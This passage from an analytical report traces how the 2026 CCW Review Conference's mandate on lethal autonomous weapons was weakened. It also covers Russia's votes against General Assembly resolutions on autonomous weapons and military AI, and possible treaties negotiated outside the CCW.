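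A large majority wanted binding rules. In October, a coalition of 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to *The Guardian* and Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main text before the conference was a draft by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, which proposed a protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline instead.

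### How the mandate shrank

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the draft were in square brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed on. Delegates then worked through most of Friday night. The table is based on Løvold's account, with the words that Russia reportedly refused at two in the morning in bold.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
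| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Starting point |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Weaker alternatives added |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Further rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer a protocol |
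| Saturday, about 2:00 | "**negotiate**, by consensus, an instrument, including **prohibitions and restrictions**" | Legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Refused words gone |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is already a framework treaty with protocols attached. During the night it became a plain protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and finally an instrument without that presumption. Løvold describes these changes as concessions by the majority to bring in both Russia and the United States.

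Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected that this was a tactic. Either way, it would explain why Russia kept arguing over a verb after the other delegations had stopped trying to settle the instrument's legal force.

Other sources support the outline of this account. Thöni said afterwards that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters described the outcome as "weakened by opposition from Russia" in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. Kommersant reported that delegates worked on the wording until about five in the morning. None of the three reports mentions the objection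 to "prohibitions and restrictions", for which the source is Løvold's account.

That objection is odd, because the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Removing the phrase does not rule out a ban on some weapons. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons IHL can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. But a delegation that wants to discuss bans can no longer cite the mandate to insist on it.

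The change of verb probably matters less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution setting up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that process produced a treaty. Losing the word "protocol" mattered more. The conference left it to the GGE to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The GGE also decides by consensus, so Russia can object there and again when the text reaches the parties.

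Opinions of the result varied. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". A diplomat who had been in the talks told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the mandate was at least short. Russia accepted more than it had in 2023, when the task was only to formulate elements.

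### How far Russia alone decided the outcome

A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened in the six months before September. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that position. The United States also formally approached at least six governments about the GGE's draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. According to *The Guardian*, as cited in Bot Mutiny, the United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with IHL. That is close to Russia's position on human control.

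Israel's role is less visible. Reuters listed Israel, the United States and Russia among the large arms producers that opposed binding rules in November. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, reported in its 2026 yearbook that Israel, China, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the GGE's description of autonomous weapons. Most states wanted to delete it. A rule limited to lethal systems could exclude weapons meant to wreck equipment or injure people without killing them.

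Russia demanded restrictions on observers, which the United States openly opposed. In September the two countries worked together to cut the GGE's report. At the Review Conference the majority gave up the binding protocol to satisfy both countries, so Russia was not solely responsible for the week's largest loss. Only the last change, between the two o'clock and half past three texts, appears to be Russia's work alone.

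Even that is uncertain, because when decisions need consensus, a state that shares an objection can keep quiet while another state makes it, and Thöni spoke of "some countries". If Russia had accepted the two o'clock text and nobody else had objected, the parties would have had a mandate to negotiate an instrument containing prohibitions. They would still not have agreed to make it binding, and the United States could have blocked that later on its own.

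## Russia's votes against the General Assembly resolutions

Russia can block a text in the Geneva talks but can only vote against one in the General Assembly. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), each over Russia's opposition, and its First Committee approved another draft in autumn 2026. None of the three resolutions started treaty negotiations. Russia's main stated objection is that they set up a rival to the Geneva talks.

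### What each resolution asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), adopted as Resolution 78/241, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on these weapons and report on them. It also asked him to invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the report came out in August 2024 and drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. Russia made one of the submissions, although it had voted against the resolution.

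Resolution 79/62 went further by setting up two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to every UN member, observers and campaign groups (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)). It also called on the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year early. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

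Resolution 80/57 was more modest. It called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but set no place or date, which disappointed the campaign.

In autumn 2026 the First Committee approved a new draft with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia probably voted no again, since its officials were still rejecting new restrictions that autumn. The Assembly voted on the earlier texts in December, but it is unclear whether it had voted on this one by 5 December 2026.

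| Text | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 78/241 | Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 | First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Russia and two others |
| 79/62 | Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
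| 80/57 | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia and four others |
| 80/57 | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 draft | First Committee, autumn 2026 | 163 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2026 draft | Full Assembly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The committee's 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The full Assembly's 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

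Support for the resolutions has been very high from the start and has hardly grown. Of the states that voted or abstained, 91 per cent were in favour in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. Human Rights Watch saw "wide and growing" support in the rise from 152 votes in favour to 166, but higher attendance explains much of that rise. According to the UN General Assembly's voting record, 26 members did not vote in December 2023, compared with nine a year later.

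### The paragraphs Russia opposed

Delegations in the First Committee can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs of a draft resolution. In 2023 Russia voted against four paragraphs of the draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to the official record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (United Nations, 2023). One noted a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technology, and another praised conferences on autonomous weapons that states such as Costa Rica and Luxembourg had hosted. A third invited the views of non-state organisations, and the fourth put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year.

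In 2024 the number of paragraphs Russia opposed rose to ten. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) lists four paragraphs of the preamble, including one that noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty based on the two-tier model. Of the other six, five set up the New York consultations and one again kept LAWS on the agenda.

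Most of Russia's objections concerned procedure: where states would meet, who else could speak, and whether they would take up the subject again the following year. On substance, it complained that the texts dwelt on risks and ignored the weapons' advantages, and it repeated its view that existing law is sufficient. The paragraphs it listed as objectionable did not include the one reaffirming that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL).

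One of Russia's legal objections is that human rights law covers only peacetime. It argued this in November 2025, when it complained that the new draft applied that law to autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The objection is weak because the International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights protections do not simply cease in war.

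Russia had a better case against the words "with a view to future negotiations", which it said prejudged the GGE's work and revised its mandate. The mandate did not mention negotiations, so the Assembly was pointing the group towards a goal that CCW parties had not agreed on.

### Whether a second forum undermines the first

Russia calls the GGE "the only and best forum" for LAWS. It argues that all the states that develop and use these weapons take part, and that the group balances humanitarian concerns with legitimate defence interests. States outside the CCW may also attend. In Russia's view, talks in New York would add nothing and would make it harder for the GGE to bring positions closer together.

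Russia is largely right that the main military powers should take part in drafting a treaty. Without them, the treaty might ignore how their weapons work, and they would be unlikely to join it. But those powers are also UN members and could attend talks in New York. Russia later dismissed the May 2025 consultations as a repetition of familiar positions by "a limited number of participating States", although 96 states attended, about half the UN's membership.

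The claim about balance is more doubtful, because consensus gives the most leverage to states that would be content with no text at all.

The GGE is also less open than Russia suggests, since states that are not party to the CCW can attend only as observers. Russia said on 6 November 2024 that "all interested parties are welcome", but that same month it refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting without new limits on observers. A year later it objected to campaign groups, academics and companies taking part "on an equal footing with States" in discussions on LAWS.

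Russia cites the 11 guiding principles of 2019 as confirmation that the GGE is the only proper forum. But the principles describe the CCW as "an appropriate" forum, which does not rule out others.

Supporters of the New York talks reply that the Assembly includes every UN member and that they turned to it because the need for consensus had stalled the talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch argued that the Assembly could also give more time to ethics, human rights, proliferation and the risk of an arms race. To limit any conflict between the two forums, Resolution 79/62 invited the GGE's chair to brief the consultations, asked that they be held after a GGE session if possible, and encouraged more states to join the CCW.

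There is little sign that the New York consultations damaged the GGE. Support for its draft grew afterwards and the group adopted a report, though the consultations may not have caused either. Russia's suspicion about their purpose was still reasonable, because Human Rights Watch openly urged governments to attend "with the goal of adopting a legally binding treaty".

Russia's preference for the CCW does not by itself explain its votes against the resolutions, because other states share that preference and still voted yes. The United States said in 2023 that it did not support "a parallel process" on LAWS, then voted for the resolution. In November 2025 the United Kingdom, speaking for 15 states including Japan, Australia and Turkey, insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW, but it also thanked Austria, which had drafted the resolution, and welcomed the call for the GGE to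 finish its work. Russia gave a more direct reason in 2023, when it said it opposed any binding instrument on LAWS.

### The resolutions on military AI

Russia also opposed a separate set of resolutions on military uses of AI in general, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. It voted against the first, resolution 79/239, in 2024, but sent a detailed submission to the report that the resolution requested. In 2025 it voted against a follow-up that set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Assembly adopted that text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and the United States also voted no.

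Russia objected that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia also questioned the value of paying for new meetings when states could discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost.

That suggestion helps explain what Russia wants from a forum. The commission includes all UN members and is outside the CCW, so being outside the CCW cannot be Russia's only objection to a discussion. But the commission also works by consensus, and Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, named "the principle of consensus" as one of its merits. He also welcomed a new UN body on cybersecurity that will decide even procedural matters by consensus.

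Russia is willing to use contested votes to advance its own causes. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to adopt a Russian resolution against being the first to place weapons in space. The resolution urged states to start work on a draft treaty by Russia and China. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had objected that the draft does not define a weapon in space, an objection much like Russia's own about lethal autonomous weapons. However, Russia and China had submitted the draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, another body that decides by consensus.

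More states sided with Russia on AI in nuclear command systems. Russia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against a 2025 resolution demanding that humans keep control of those systems. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

### How Russia's company changed

Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against the first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems in December 2023. A year later, according to the UN General Assembly's record, India abstained, Mali voted in favour, and North Korea moved from abstaining to voting no. That left only Belarus and North Korea voting with Russia, and neither was a leading developer of these weapons.

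The United States voted no in 2025 after supporting both earlier texts. Israel, which had abstained twice, also voted no. China has abstained every time.

The American shift was smaller in substance than it looks. The United States had already said in 2023 that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, and Human Rights Watch mainly blamed it for the lack of a negotiating mandate in the 2024 resolution. The United States now went further and opposed even a modest text. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it warned, on the related military AI resolution, of "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Russia voted the same way for a quite different reason, its complaint about a Western approach.

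An abstention is weak evidence of sympathy with Russia. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024, and of these only Poland abstained again in 2025.

### What a no vote can and cannot do

Russia's votes against the resolutions did not stop the Secretary-General's report or the New York consultations, or remove lethal autonomous weapons systems from the Assembly's agenda. The votes also made little difference to Russia's legal duties, since the resolutions were not binding even on the states that supported them.

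A no vote can still have some legal use. Lawyers sometimes cite Assembly resolutions as evidence of customary law, which is general state practice that states accept as law. Opposition from major military powers makes it harder to argue that a rule has become customary. Many lawyers also accept that a state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. So far this matters little for lethal autonomous weapons, because the resolutions mostly arrange reports and meetings and contain no detailed rules that could become customary law.

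Voting no may even have reduced Russia's influence over the wording, because sponsors have little reason to make concessions to a state that will oppose the text anyway. In 2024, the United States opposed a negotiating mandate, the sponsors left it out, and the United States voted yes.

### Treaties outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can also negotiate one in a forum where Russia has no veto, such as the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after three states had blocked consensus. By November 2025, the treaty had 117 parties.

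Some states still object that the Arms Trade Treaty was adopted by a vote. Cuba complained in 2023 of "a premature vote when the negotiations had not yet been concluded", and Iran said in 2025 that it could not accept calls to join a treaty adopted without consensus. IANSA's *Update 4 UNGA First Committee 2021* (2021) recorded similar objections from Syria and Nicaragua. Adopting a treaty on autonomous weapons by vote would be harder. The 2013 conference had a treaty text ready for adoption, whereas the Group of Governmental Experts has produced only possible elements of an instrument, and the opponents now include the United States as well as Russia.

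Governments have also negotiated weapons bans outside the UN's forums. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It opened for signature in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. Russia joined neither treaty, and in December 2025 it cast the only vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the landmine treaty.

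A process like these could begin without agreement in the CCW. Around 100 states supported binding rules at the November 2026 Review Conference, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. But such a process would risk losing other states besides Russia and the United States. The 15 states that insist on using the CCW include several with advanced armed forces. Pakistan told the First Committee that it does not support major arms treaties concluded outside the UN, though that objection would not apply to negotiations under the General Assembly.

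None of these treaties would bind Russia unless it joined, and its forces have used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine. A treaty can also become harder for its members to keep when a dangerous neighbour stays out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Supporters answer that a treaty can influence states that have not joined it by making a weapon less acceptable. India offers some evidence for this. It has not joined the landmine treaty, but it told the First Committee in 2023 that it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, supports their eventual elimination and attends the treaty's meetings as an observer. This is India's own account, and it does not prove that the treaty caused the moratorium.

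This kind of pressure would probably work less well on autonomous weapons. Investigators can identify a mine from its remains, but wreckage from a loitering munition may not show whether a person approved the strike. Russia could deny breaking a norm, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The stronger case for a treaty without Russia is its effect on the states that join. The treaty could specify for their commanders how long a check at launch remains valid and when a person must look at the target again, and forbid their companies to export weapons that do not meet those rules.
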